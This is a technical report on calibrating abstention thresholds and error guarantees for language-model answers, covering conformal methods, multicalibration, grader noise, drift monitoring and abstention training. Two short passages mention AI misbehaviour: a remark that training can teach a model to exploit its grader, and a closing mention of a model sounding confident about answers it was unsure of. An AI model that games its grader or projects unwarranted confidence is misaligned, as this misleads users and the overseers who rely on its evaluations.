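Errors can also be concentrated in the overlap between two listed groups. If a system gives 100 medical answers and 100 Spanish answers, and the only wrong ones are the 10 that belong to both groups, each group has an error rate of 10%, but every medical answer in Spanish is wrong. The same can happen in a subgroup nobody thought to list, such as medical questions about children's doses. If answers to these questions make up a tenth of the accepted medical answers, a 10% error limit for medicine allows all of them to be wrong.

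Developers can search the calibration errors for such subgroups, but some will look bad by chance. Suppose 100 separate subgroups each have 50 accepted answers and a true error rate of 10%. There is about a 61% chance that at least one shows 11 or more errors, a rate of 22% or higher.

Redrawing the groups after such a search also biases the error estimates for the groups that remain, which look safer than they are if the developer has moved the questions the model answered wrongly into a new group. A developer who changes the list therefore needs fresh labelled questions to certify both the new group and the groups it came from.

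## Thresholds that vary with the features of a question

The threshold can depend on features of the question, such as its length, its subject or an estimate of its difficulty. Setting one threshold for easy questions and another for hard ones requires a cutoff, and two questions on either side of it may be almost equally hard. Without assumptions, no useful method can guarantee the error rate for every question, but a guarantee can cover more than a short list of groups.

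### From groups to weighting functions

Let $X$ be the features of a question. Let $M$ be 1 if the method misses, for example because its set of candidate answers leaves out the correct one, and 0 otherwise. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from an equivalence. The miss rate is α at almost every value of $X$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,(M-\alpha)] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f.$$

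They then require this only for the functions in a class that the developer chooses. If $f$ is 1 for every question, the equation becomes $\mathbb{E}[M] = \alpha$, the usual marginal guarantee for the whole population. If $f$ is 1 for questions in a group $G$ and 0 for all others, it becomes

$$P(M=1,\ X \in G) = \alpha\,P(X \in G), \quad \text{so} \quad P(M=1 \mid X \in G) = \alpha,$$

which is the group guarantee.

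Weighting by any other function that is never negative changes the mix of questions. If $f(X)$ is a question's length, the miss rate is α in a population where the ratio of 200-word to 100-word questions has doubled. The guarantee therefore holds under this particular shift towards longer questions, as long as the method performs as well as before on questions with the same features.

If the equation holds for each of the $d$ functions that the developer lists, it also holds for every weighted sum of them. Groups can overlap, but an overlap such as medical questions in Spanish gets its own guarantee only if it is also listed.

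### Fitting the threshold by quantile regression

Split conformal prediction uses one cut-off, and about a share $1-\alpha$ of the true answers' calibration scores $S$ fall below it. The same cut-off comes from minimising the pinball loss, which for a cut-off $g$ is

$$\ell(g, S) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(S-g) & \text{if } S \ge g, \\ \alpha\,(g-S) & \text{if } S < g. \end{cases}$$

Raising the cut-off $g$ by a small amount lowers the loss at rate $1-\alpha$ for each score above $g$ and increases it at rate $\alpha$ for each score below. The two effects balance when a fraction $\alpha$ of the scores lies above $g$.

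Gibbs and colleagues replace the single number $g$ with a function $g(X)$ from the chosen class, which makes this a quantile regression. For a new question, the procedure is:

1. Guess a value $s$ for the unknown score of its true answer.
2. Fit the function $g_s$ that minimises the total pinball loss over the $n$ calibration questions and the new question, using $s$ as the new question's score.
3. Put a candidate answer in the set if its own score $s$ satisfies $s \le g_s(X)$.

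At the minimum, a small change to the fitted function in the direction of any $f$ in the class leaves the total loss unchanged. If no score lies exactly on the fitted curve, this means that

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} f(X_i)\left(\mathbf{1}\{S_i > g(X_i)\} - \alpha\right) = 0.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{S_i > g(X_i)\}$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. When the guess $s$ is the true score, the new question has the same role in the fit as every calibration question. By exchangeability, the expected value of its term equals the expected average, which is zero. This step fails in LEC's proof.

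In practice, the curve passes exactly through some of the scores, which makes the method slightly conservative. With a list of $m$ groups and continuous scores, the miss rate in a group $G$ is at most α and at least $\alpha - m/[(n+1)P(G)]$. For 20 groups and 10,000 calibration questions, a group with 5% of the questions could have a miss rate four percentage points below the target. With 1,000 calibration questions, the possible gap grows to 40 points, so the lower limit is uninformative. Randomising the borderline cases makes the miss rate exactly α.

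Gibbs and colleagues prove that if one value of $s$ is too high to pass, all higher values fail too, so a binary search can find the cut-off without trying every value.

They compared their method with ordinary quantile regression, which leaves out the new question. In simulations with one function for every 10 to 20 calibration points, ordinary quantile regression missed noticeably more often than the target allowed. Their guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, although in the simulations the miss rates for individual calibration sets stayed close to the target.

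### Filtering false claims from long answers

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied this construction to language models in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. They built on a method by Mohri and Hashimoto that splits a long answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those with low confidence. The method succeeds if no false claim remains. For each calibration answer, $S$ is the lowest confidence cut-off that removes every false claim. Quantile regression then makes the cut-off depend on the prompt and response.

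Deleting enough claims to be 90% sure that none of the remaining ones is false can leave very little text. When Cherian and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target required deleting almost the whole answer, but at 63% the filter could keep nearly all of it. They therefore vary the target by prompt and tell the user what it is. They use separate data to predict which target will preserve at least 70% of the claims.

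A reported probability is useful only if it is accurate. Adding functions of the target itself to the class guarantees that, among answers with a reported probability of 70% to 80%, the share without false claims matches the average reported probability. Further functions can enforce this condition within each topic. If the class contains only a constant function, the reported probabilities need to be right only on average. In a simulation with this choice, the true success rate was unrelated to the reported one.

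They tested the method on four sets of medical questions, using 100 random splits into 2,354 calibration questions and 500 test questions. At a fixed 90% target, the filter kept 24% of claims on average with a standard confidence score and 39% with a learned combination of four scores. When the target varied, the filter kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers, but the reported probabilities were only 50% to 85%. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge which of its own claims agreed with the reference answers, many of which came from language models, so the guarantee applies to those judgements.

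In a second test, the model wrote short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. Because the scores were poor, Cherian and colleagues counted a biography as a success if it had at most three false claims. With one cut-off for everyone, the failure rate depended on how many people had viewed the person's page. The feature-dependent cut-off evened this out by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

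With a poor score, the guarantee still holds but the user gets less output, as with abstention. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) makes the same point about a more recent claim filter, which is calibrated separately for each group.

### Conditional Factuality Control

Ye and colleagues' method, Conditional Factuality Control, applies quantile regression to sets of sampled answers. A second model, the verifier, scores each sampled answer, and a lower score means a better rating. The success score $S(X)$ is the lowest verifier score among the correct samples. Suppose three samples have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and only the first is wrong. The success score is then 0.3, and any threshold of at least 0.3 gives the user a set with a correct answer. At 0.3, the set also includes the wrong answer, because its score of 0.1 is below the threshold.

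For a new question $x$, let $g_x(s)$ be the value the regression fits at $x$ when $s$ is the guess for its success score. The method uses the threshold

$$\hat\lambda(x) = \sup\{s \in [0,1] : s \le g_x(s)\},$$

the highest guess that does not exceed its own fitted value. They call this a fixed-point rule. If the true success score satisfies $S \le g_x(S)$, then $S$ is one of the guesses in this set, so it can't exceed $\hat\lambda(x)$, and the correct sample passes.

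Their theorem assumes exchangeable data and a class made of weighted sums of a finite list of features. For any function $f$ in the class that is never negative and has a positive average, it states that

$$P_f(\text{at least one accepted answer is correct}) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $P_f$ is the probability after reweighting the questions by $f$. The probability also averages over calibration sets.

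The theorem needs another condition, because no threshold can produce a set that contains a correct answer if the model never samples one. In their simulations, Ye and colleagues assign a success score of 1 to questions without a correct sample. Such a question then counts as a success in the proof whenever the threshold is 1, even though every answer in the set is wrong.

The next table compares success rates in the worst difficulty group. The uncorrected version learns a threshold from the features but leaves out the exact conformal correction. The TriviaQA and GSM8K results are for the version the theorem covers, which shows every answer below the threshold.

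| Questions | Target | Worst group, one cut-off | Worst group, uncorrected | Worst group, full method | Answers shown, one cut-off | Answers shown, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 88.7% | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 65.1% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 95% | 79.9% | 88.5% | 88.9% | 4.7 | 4.1 |

Letting the threshold vary with a question's features clearly helps on hard questions. The exact correction adds little on the real datasets, as expected, because one extra question hardly changes a fit with few features and a large calibration set. The simulation also used a large calibration set, of 10,000 questions, so its gap of more than four points probably comes from another difference between the two versions.

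On TriviaQA, a still more cautious variant also succeeded on 76.3% of the hard group. The 80% target probably could not be met because the model sampled a correct answer to only about 76% of those questions. Ye and colleagues also tested a version that shortens the answer sets. It showed 1.2 answers per question on average, but its success rate in the worst group was 65.4%, about the same as with a single cut-off.

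The more cautious variant aims for a guarantee that holds for the threshold actually obtained, but only on average over all questions. It adds a safety margin that shrinks with the square root of the calibration set's size. Its proof has a gap because it applies the main theorem to a regression that penalizes large coefficients, and Gibbs and colleagues show that such a penalty can move the miss rate away from α. The simulations also set δ to 0.90, which by the theorem's definition allows the guarantee to fail for nine calibration sets in ten.

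The method's looser thresholds for hard questions are of little use to a system that gives one answer, because such a system usually needs stricter thresholds for those questions. On GSM8K, the answer the verifier scored highest was right 96.4% of the time overall and 86.5% of the time in the hardest fifth of questions. A system that always gave this answer would already have an overall error rate below 5%, but to meet a 5% limit in the hardest fifth too, it would have to abstain on at least 9% of those questions.

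### Selecting answers afterwards

A guarantee that holds for every group can fail for the outputs that users see. Suppose a claim filter has to avoid false claims in 90% of biographies of obscure people. For 100 such people, it deletes every claim in 85 biographies, and 10 of the remaining 15 include a false claim. The empty biographies count as successes because they contain no false claims, so the filter meets its 90% target. But two thirds of the biographies that users see contain an error.

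If each answer has only one claim, deleting it is the same as abstaining. Cherian and colleagues' guarantee then limits joint risk within each group, or under each weighting function, but does not limit the error rate among accepted answers.

Including acceptance in the class of functions helps only partly. If a system considers only answers with an uncertainty score below 0.3, the class can include a function that is 1 for those answers and 0 for all others. The guarantee then covers the answers that pass this check. But the filter may still delete some of them, and which ones it deletes depends on the fitted cut-off, so a function fixed before calibration can't describe this second selection.

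*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) shows that an error guarantee can fail for selected cases. In a drug-discovery dataset, researchers would naturally pick compounds whose prediction sets contained only the label "active". The sets had a nominal miss rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the selected ones were wrong. Selection breaks exchangeability because the chosen compounds no longer resemble the calibration compounds as a whole.

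Jin and Ren restore the guarantee by finding calibration cases that could have taken the place of the selected new case. They swap each calibration case with the new one, run the selection rule again and keep the calibration case if it is selected in the new case's position. They compute the conformal cut-off from the cases they keep. If the rule is a fixed limit on the uncertainty score, they keep the calibration cases that pass it. When the rule also depends on true answers, they repeat the procedure for each possible answer to the new question.

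Their theorem guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ given that the case was selected. It assumes that the data are exchangeable and that the selection rule does not depend on the order of the calibration cases. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. As with small groups, a 10% target requires at least nine comparable cases; with fewer, the prediction set must include every possible answer.

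The set may again hold several candidates, which is a problem for abstention. Suppose a system selects the questions for which an ordinary conformal method leaves one candidate. After Jin and Ren's correction, some of those questions may have three candidates. If the system then abstains on them, it makes a new selection that the correction didn't account for. The method suits a doctor who can work with a short list of diagnoses better than it suits a chat model that has to give one answer.

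### Correcting the score across overlapping groups

Another approach is to correct the model's stated confidence and use the same threshold for every question. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of answers with a score of 80% are correct. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues explain in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) why calibration is too weak for language models. A calibrated score can be too low for questions about US state capitals and too high for citations in functional analysis, because the errors cancel when the two are averaged together.

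Multicalibration requires the score to be right within every listed group at every confidence level. If $c(X)$ is the stated probability that an answer is correct and $E$ is 1 for a wrong answer, the condition is

$$P(E=0 \mid c(X)=p,\ X \in G) = p \quad \text{for every level } p \text{ and group } G.$$

In the earlier example of 100 answers with the same uncertainty score, a calibrated confidence score would be 94.2% for every answer. A score multicalibrated for easy and hard questions would be 98% for the 90 answers to easy questions and 60% for the 10 answers to hard ones, so a single 90% cut-off would accept only the answers to easy questions.

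Detommaso and colleagues start with an existing score and round it to a grid of levels. They find the combination of group and level with the largest error, weighted by how common that combination is. Then they shift its scores by the average error, round again and repeat. Because groups can overlap, correcting one can increase the error in another, but each correction reduces the overall squared error, so the process must eventually stop.

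Chat questions rarely come with group labels, so Detommaso and colleagues form groups by clustering numerical representations of the prompts and by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They report better calibration and accuracy than existing methods across several question-answering datasets.

Unlike the guarantees for answer sets, exact multicalibration does carry over to accepted single answers. If the system answers only when $c(X) \ge 1-\alpha$, then for each group

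$$P(E=1 \mid c(X) \ge 1-\alpha,\ X \in G) = \mathbb{E}[1-c(X) \mid c(X) \ge 1-\alpha,\ X \in G] \le \alpha.$$

The catch is that the algorithm achieves this only approximately. Detommaso and colleagues allow an average squared calibration error of up to $\varepsilon/P(G)$ in each group. It follows from their definition that a group's selective risk could exceed α by up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{P(X \in G \text{ and the system answers})}}.$$

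In the invented example, accepted answers to hard questions make up 10% of all questions. With an ε of 0.001, their selective risk could be ten percentage points above the target. To reduce the excess to one point, ε would have to be 0.00001, and the algorithm would then use a grid of 100,000 confidence levels. Few developers have enough labelled questions to estimate errors at so many levels. The actual excess may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

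The algorithm can also overfit, because some combinations of group and level contain very few calibration questions. Detommaso and colleagues therefore also correct larger sets, such as all answers in a group with confidence of at least $p$. This suits abstention, because a system with a cut-off of $p$ would accept exactly those answers from the group. A developer who wants a guarantee for a particular threshold can fit the multicalibrated score on one dataset and run a binomial test for each group on a second dataset.

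### The choice of features

A guarantee for a class of functions can leave large errors that the class doesn't detect. Suppose questions are equally divided among three difficulty levels, coded as 0, 0.5 and 1, and the class contains a constant and the difficulty level. A method with a 10% target could miss on 5% of easy questions, 20% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones. The average is 10%. Weighted by difficulty, the average miss is

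$$\frac{0 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 20\% + 1 \times 5\%}{3} = 5\%,$$

which equals 10% times the average difficulty of 0.5. Both conditions hold even though medium questions have twice the permitted miss rate. Adding the square of the difficulty level would force all three rates to 10%.

On TriviaQA with a 70% target, Ye and colleagues compared three choices of features for their more cautious variant. The worst group's success rate was 53.2% with the spread of the sampled answers as a linear feature, 57.4% with the worst verifier score, and 69.2% with a feature that split questions into an easy and a hard group. It was 49.3% with one cut-off for all questions. The comparison gives the split an advantage because success was measured on the same two groups. Ye and colleagues describe the split as the best trade-off they found. If they used test results to find it, the reported rates are too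 optimistic.

Adding every feature that might matter can make the prediction sets less useful. In a simulation by Gibbs and colleagues, none of the features had anything to do with the outcome, and adding more of them enlarged the prediction sets and increased the worst deviation from the target. If there are at least as many independent functions as questions in the fit, the regression can match every score exactly, and the set then includes every possible answer. A penalty on complicated functions avoids this, but then the miss rate is no longer exactly α for every function in the class. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that developers usually don't know which class they need, because they would have to predict how future questions will differ.

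Features can also come from a classifier. Gibbs and colleagues worked with microscope images of cells from many experiments, where a single cut-off gave very different coverage between experiments. A new image has no experiment label, so they trained a model to estimate the probability that it came from each experiment and used those probabilities as features. This brought coverage close to the 90% target across experiments and cell types. A chat developer could likewise use the estimated probability that a question is medical. The guarantee would then hold for questions weighted by that probability, so medical questions that the classifier wrongly gives a low probability would count very little towards it.

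## Using abstention guarantees in a deployed chat model

Suppose the developer in the invented example fixed the threshold in advance and drew the 1,000 calibration questions independently from real traffic. The Clopper–Pearson bound on selective risk is then about 8.4% at 95% confidence, which meets the 10% target. The developer then deploys the system in a company's chat assistant. The bound applies only to the model, prompt, uncertainty score, grader and mix of questions used in calibration, any of which can change within weeks.

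### What counts as an error

Most of the experiments so far used short answers that a grader can compare with a reference. Phillips and colleagues note that errors are harder to define in open-ended tasks. If a chat reply makes ten claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, 9.6% of such replies contain at least one false claim. The developer has to decide whether one false claim makes the whole reply wrong, and whether a misleading omission does too.

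Many messages, such as greetings or requests to rewrite a paragraph, have no wrong answer. If replies to these make up 40% of accepted answers and all count as correct, a 10% error limit allows 16.7% of the factual answers to be wrong. Calibrating on factual questions alone is safer, but the developer then needs a rule for recognising them.

People can't grade thousands of replies cheaply, so developers often use another language model as the grader. Suppose it passes a share $m$ of the wrong answers and fails a share $f$ of the right ones. If the true selective risk is $R$, the recorded error rate is

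$$R_{\text{rec}} = (1-m)R + f(1-R).$$

If the grader makes mistakes at random, $m$ and $f$ both equal some rate η, and the recorded rate is $R + \eta(1-2R)$. This is above the true rate whenever $R$ is below 50%, so random mistakes make calibration more cautious. Salem and colleagues confirmed this by randomly flipping calibration labels for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, with a 10% target. The answer rate fell from 85% with clean labels to 57% with 5% of labels flipped and 9% with 10% flipped. The error rate among accepted answers fell from 7.0% to 2.8% and then 0.2%. With 10% of labels flipped, the recorded error rate would be about 10% even if every accepted answer were correct, so hardly any threshold can pass.

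A lenient grader has the opposite effect. Suppose 96 of the 800 accepted answers (12%) are wrong, and the grader marks a third of those as correct, so it records only 64 errors. The Clopper–Pearson test allows up to 65, so the developer certifies a 10% target that the system misses. A larger calibration set only makes the false result look more certain, because the recorded rate stays near 8%. With this grader, a system with a true error rate of up to 15% can appear to meet a 10% target.

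A grader may be too lenient if it has learned the same misconceptions as the model. Those misconceptions produce confident errors, which are the most likely to pass the threshold, so an agreement rate measured on all answers can overstate the grader's reliability on accepted ones. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, used GPT-5.4-nano as a grader and found that it agreed with human labels on 91.69% of about 4,300 answers. If every disagreement were a wrong answer that the grader passed, a recorded error rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 18%.

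The developer can repair the bound with a human audit. They first calibrate the recorded error rate to 9% instead of 10%. People then check 299 randomly chosen accepted answers to new questions. If the grader wrongly passed none of them, the share of accepted answers that are wrong but pass the grader is at most 1% at 95% confidence. Together, the two limits bound the true error rate among accepted answers at 10%. If each limit has a 5% chance of failing, the combined bound has at most a 10% chance of failing.

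### New prompts, subjects and model versions

A small edit to the prompt can invalidate the threshold. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge with a default template, then tried a formally worded template and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

| Template | Threshold calibrated on | Questions answered | Wrong, out of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | 86.9% | 7.3% |
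| Formal | Default | 90.0% | 7.8% |
| Reasoning | Default | 67.4% | 20.3% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 36.0% | 6.7% |

Under the reasoning template, the error rate at the old threshold was about twice the target, although the system answered fewer questions than before. Salem and colleagues explain that the template raised the scores, even for correct answers. But simply raising every score would have made the old threshold accept fewer and safer answers, so the template must also have changed the model's accuracy or the relationship between score and risk. A developer who watched only the answer rate might have concluded from its drop that the system had become more cautious. Recalibration brought the error rate back within the target, but the system then answered barely a third of questions.

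Thresholds transfer even less well between datasets. Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, such as from names in news stories to names in social media posts, or from TriviaQA to NQ Open. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the system abstained on nearly everything. This was a severe test because the base risk on the new data was 40% to 84%, so even a system with a perfect confidence score would have had to withhold at least a third of its answers to meet the target.

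Recalibrating for a new subject may take only a few hundred labels. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to the easier ARC-Challenge. With the old threshold, the system answered 29% of questions. When recalibrated on new labels alone, it answered none with 25 labels, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. When 500 new labels were pooled with the old calibration data, it answered 42%, because the old data made the threshold too strict. If the new subject were harder than the old one, pooling could make the threshold too loose.

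A model update also invalidates the calibration, even if the new version is more accurate, because both the answers and their scores change. Compressing a model to save memory has the same effect. Salem and colleagues recalibrated three models after reducing their weights from 16 bits to 4, and average error rates stayed below 10%. But Qwen3-4B's answer rate fell from 85% to 76%, and Gemma-3-4B's from 29% to 6%. They advise against keeping the old threshold, but didn't report what happens if a developer does. A developer who uses a model through another company's service should stay on a fixed version, since the error bound would no longer apply after an unannounced update.

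### Checking the error rate after launch

The calibration bound can't show whether users have started asking different questions, so the developer needs labels from current traffic to find out. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that labels a small random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds the target, the system stops making unchecked predictions and hands cases to people, and the operator may retrain the model or return to an earlier version. The system also tracks signals that need no labels, such as changes in the model's uncertainty, but uses them only to decide how many labels to collect and which repair to try.

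The sample must be random, because cases that users complain about would exaggerate the error rate and cases that staff find easy to grade would understate it. Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on image collections and simulated data, but not on chat. In those tests, it kept unsafe operation close to zero.

The developer of the chat assistant could have people grade 200 random accepted answers each week. With a 10% error target and δ of 5%, the week passes if at most 12 are wrong. To limit the chance of wrongly passing any week in a year to 5%, the developer can divide δ by 52, which lowers the maximum to 7. Either way, the result covers only the week that has just ended, and the error rate could change if users start asking new kinds of questions.

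Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, aim for a guarantee that the developer can check after every answer. They describe a hospital that updates its medical chat model weekly on its own data. Under its contract, an automatic checker may flag at most 5% of the released answers, for instance for a wrong dose. A guarantee that holds on average over many hospitals wouldn't help, because the contract covers only this one. Calibration on last week's score doesn't carry over to this week's either.

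The method keeps a running total for each of 15 thresholds. Each total starts at 1, grows slightly when an answer within the threshold passes the checker, and shrinks when such an answer fails. If the threshold's risk is at or above the limit, the total isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most δ. The hospital can therefore look at the totals as often as it likes. It divides δ among the thresholds and uses the loosest one whose total has reached 1 divided by its share of δ.

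An update can make a certified threshold unsafe, so the proof assumes that safe thresholds change little. The hospital could instead restart the totals at each update, but this may take too much data. Suppose the limit is 5%, δ is 5%, and a threshold accepts 80% of answers, of which the checker flags 2%. Under the paper's rule for how fast the total may grow, certification takes roughly 10,000 questions. The rule permits much larger steps than those used here, and with the largest step, certification would take about 670 questions.

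Khosravi and Huo also state that the guarantee covers only what the checker can detect. The method needs the checker's result for withheld answers too. If the checker is fast enough to run before release, the hospital can block every answer it flags.

### Thresholds that adjust to feedback

A system can adjust its threshold after every question instead of recalibrating at intervals. One rule tightens the threshold by $\gamma(1-\alpha)$ after a wrong answer and loosens it by $\gamma\alpha$ after a correct answer or an abstention, where $\gamma$ is a small step size. If the threshold stays within fixed limits, the tightening and loosening must nearly cancel over a long period, which happens when a share of about $\alpha$ of all questions gets a wrong answer. The rule therefore controls joint risk. If the system answers half of all questions, a share of about $2\alpha$ of its answers is wrong.

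A version that adjusts its threshold only after answering would control the error rate among accepted answers. But if the threshold ever became so strict that the system stopped answering, the threshold would never change again.

Kotte found that an adaptive threshold also missed the target on 14 of the 16 dataset transfers, with every step size tested. Under gradual drift it seemed to work much better, missing the target in 1 of 25 cases, compared with 15 of 25 for a fixed threshold. But the formula printed in the paper moves the threshold the wrong way, loosening it after an error and tightening it after an abstention. If the experiments used this formula, their results are weak evidence about how well adaptive thresholds work.

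In a chat service, feedback usually comes from users who click thumbs up or down, and they can rate only the answers they see. ExAUL, a method Lee and colleagues designed for this setting, assigns a weight to each of 1,000 candidate thresholds, draws one at random for each question, and lowers the weights of thresholds that lead to errors or needless abstentions. A rating on an answer with an uncertainty score of 0.3 applies to every threshold of 0.3 or higher, since they would all have shown the same answer. When the system withholds an answer with a score of 0.7, there is no rating to show whether the answer was right, so the method can use only the fact that every threshold below 0.7 would also have withheld it.

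ExAUL's guarantee holds even if future questions don't resemble past ones. It covers the error rate over the whole stream of questions. The amount by which that rate may exceed the target shrinks as the stream gets longer, but it can still be large. With 30,000 questions, a δ of 5% and an answer rate of 80%, the theorem allows an excess of 9.2 percentage points, so a 10% target guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 19%.

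The method did better than this in their experiments. With GPT-5.4 and a 10% target, the error rate over 60,000 questions was 7.0% when a fifth of them came from the harder dataset, Natural Questions, and 13.8% when four fifths did. Across the mixed streams tested, 16% to 21% of the answers to Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% for TriviaQA. The overall error rate can therefore hide a higher rate on hard questions when the threshold adapts to the stream, as it does when the threshold is fixed.

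These experiments also rely on a grader that knows the correct answer and rates every answer shown. Real users rate few answers, and those who ask because they don't know the answer may act as lenient graders, giving a thumbs up to plausible falsehoods.

Kotte offers a proof that feedback on shown answers alone can't support a guarantee at every moment. In the proof, an adversary makes the system's first answer wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%. The same adversary would also defeat a system that learns the correct answer to every question, but only after deciding whether to answer. Kotte's own monitor with full feedback met the target on all 16 transfers, but its theorem gives a weaker guarantee, which bounds only an average over past questions that pass a given threshold.

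With partial feedback, testing whether a looser threshold would be safe means showing users riskier answers. A developer can avoid this by having staff grade a random sample of withheld answers.

### Conversations

The binomial bound assumes that questions are drawn independently, but questions from one conversation share a topic and a user, and a mistake in the second reply may reappear in the fifth. The developer can restore independence by drawing conversations at random and grading one randomly chosen question from each. The result is an average over conversations, so a conversation with 50 questions counts the same as a conversation with one.

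A user may care more about whether the whole conversation is free of errors. If a conversation has ten answers and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error can be anywhere from 10%, if the errors always occur together, to 100%, if they never do. If the errors are independent, it is 65%. The developer can get a useful bound by counting a conversation as wrong if any answer in it is wrong. If the abstention threshold is fixed in advance and 29 test conversations contain no errors, the developer can then conclude with 95% confidence that at most 10% of conversations contain an error.

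Old conversation logs are a poor source for this calibration because the threshold affects what users do next. A user who gets a refusal may rephrase the question, break it into parts or leave. A log recorded under one threshold doesn't contain the messages users would have sent under another, so the developer has to collect new conversations using the threshold they want to test.

A user can also get a wrong answer past the threshold by retrying. Suppose each try at a question has a 20% chance of producing a wrong answer with a low uncertainty score. A user who tries five times has a 67% chance of seeing at least one such answer. The developer should include retries in the calibration or limit them.

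Lee and colleagues simulated conversations in which GPT-5.4-mini asked up to ten questions about a passage, GPT-5.4 answered them, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers. After 15,000 questions, ExAUL had reduced the error rate from about 19% to about 11%, still slightly above the 10% target. The simulated user always gave feedback promptly, and it is unclear how well the method would work with real users.

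Users may also ask harder questions over time. Salem and colleagues suggest that this can happen as people resolve the easier ones, and people may also come to rely on a better model for harder work. As the earlier example showed, a change in the mix of questions alone can push the error rate above the target.

Questions arrive without difficulty labels, so the developer can't see this directly, but graders can label the questions in the weekly sample by difficulty. If hard questions make up an eighth of accepted answers, a sample of 200 contains about 25 of them. That is too few to certify a 10% error rate even if all 25 answers are correct, so the developer should grade extra answers to hard questions.

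### What happens to withheld questions

When a model withholds an answer, the simplest response is "I don't know", but the system can also pass the question to a stronger model. In *LEC*, Wang and colleagues describe a system that passes a question to a second model if the first model's uncertainty score is above its threshold. If the second model's score is also above its own threshold, the system abstains.

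Bounding each model's error rate separately does not bound the combined system's error rate, because the second model receives only the questions the first one did not answer. Suppose the first model gives the same 800 answers as before, with 54 errors. When the developer tests the second model on all 1,000 questions, it gives 850 answers with 60 errors, or 7.1%. But on the 200 questions the first model left unanswered, it gives 120 answers with 42 errors. The combined system therefore gives 920 answers with 96 errors, or 10.4%, although each model met the 10% target when tested alone.

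Wang and colleagues therefore calibrate both thresholds together. They apply LEC's usual rule to the combined system's answers and choose the passing pair that lets the system answer the most questions. This rule can miss its target even on average over calibration sets, as the counterexample with 25 calibration questions showed. Searching over pairs also makes it easier to find thresholds that look good by luck. For a high-probability guarantee, the developer can list pairs in advance and apply the binomial test to the combined system's answers for each pair, either in a fixed order or with δ divided among the pairs.

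The developer can also send withheld questions to a person. In the invented example, staff would receive 200 questions, 94 of which the model would have answered correctly. If staff answer 10 of the 200 wrongly, the service as a whole makes 64 errors in 1,000 answers, or 6.4%. The certified bound still holds for the model's accepted answers, but the developer has to measure the staff's error rate separately.

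Handing questions over to staff also provides the missing feedback on answers the model withheld. If staff record whether each withheld answer was right, the developer learns how looser thresholds would have performed without showing those answers to users. Staff should answer before they see the model's attempt, since a fluent wrong answer could mislead them.

### Training the model to abstain

A developer can also train the model itself to say "I don't know". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared this approach with thresholds at equal answer rates. They separated two ways in which a method can lower selective risk. In this report's notation, with answer rate π and base risk $R_0$ before any training,

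$$R = \frac{R_0}{\pi} - G - \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,D.$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers that training corrects minus the number it makes wrong, as a share of accepted answers. $D$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. The invented example has no training, so $G$ is zero. $D$ is 106 out of 200, or 53%. The formula gives 20% − 13.25% = 6.75%, as before.

They applied the formula to TruthRL, a method that gives the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. On average across three models and three sets of factual questions, the original model got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for a threshold on the answer's probability. TruthRL had lower error rates than either, but its advantage over semantic entropy came from better answers,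 with a $G$ of about 5 percentage points.

This suggests training a model only for accuracy and adding a threshold afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this, scoring each answer with a classifier that predicts from the model's internal representations whether the answer is right. At equal answer rates, their mean error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other methods that train models to abstain. The lead over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly better on average. All three models were small and the questions were short, so the result may not hold for long chat replies.

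The threshold has a clearer advantage when the developer needs a guarantee. They can check the error rate of a model trained to abstain with one binomial test, but if the model fails, there is no threshold to tighten. Changing the training reward barely helps, since TruthRL's answer rate varied by less than 5 points across three rewards in eight of nine settings. The developer could add a threshold to the trained model, but this can only lower its answer rate.

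Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, so the developer has to fit the score and calibrate the threshold after training. Zhang and colleagues also graded test answers with a different model from the one that graded training answers, because training can teach a model to exploit its grader. A developer should likewise grade calibration answers with a model that wasn't the grader in training.

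The tone of a reply can't replace a calibrated score. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases where the model sounded confident about an answer it was unsure of.

### What a deployer should publish

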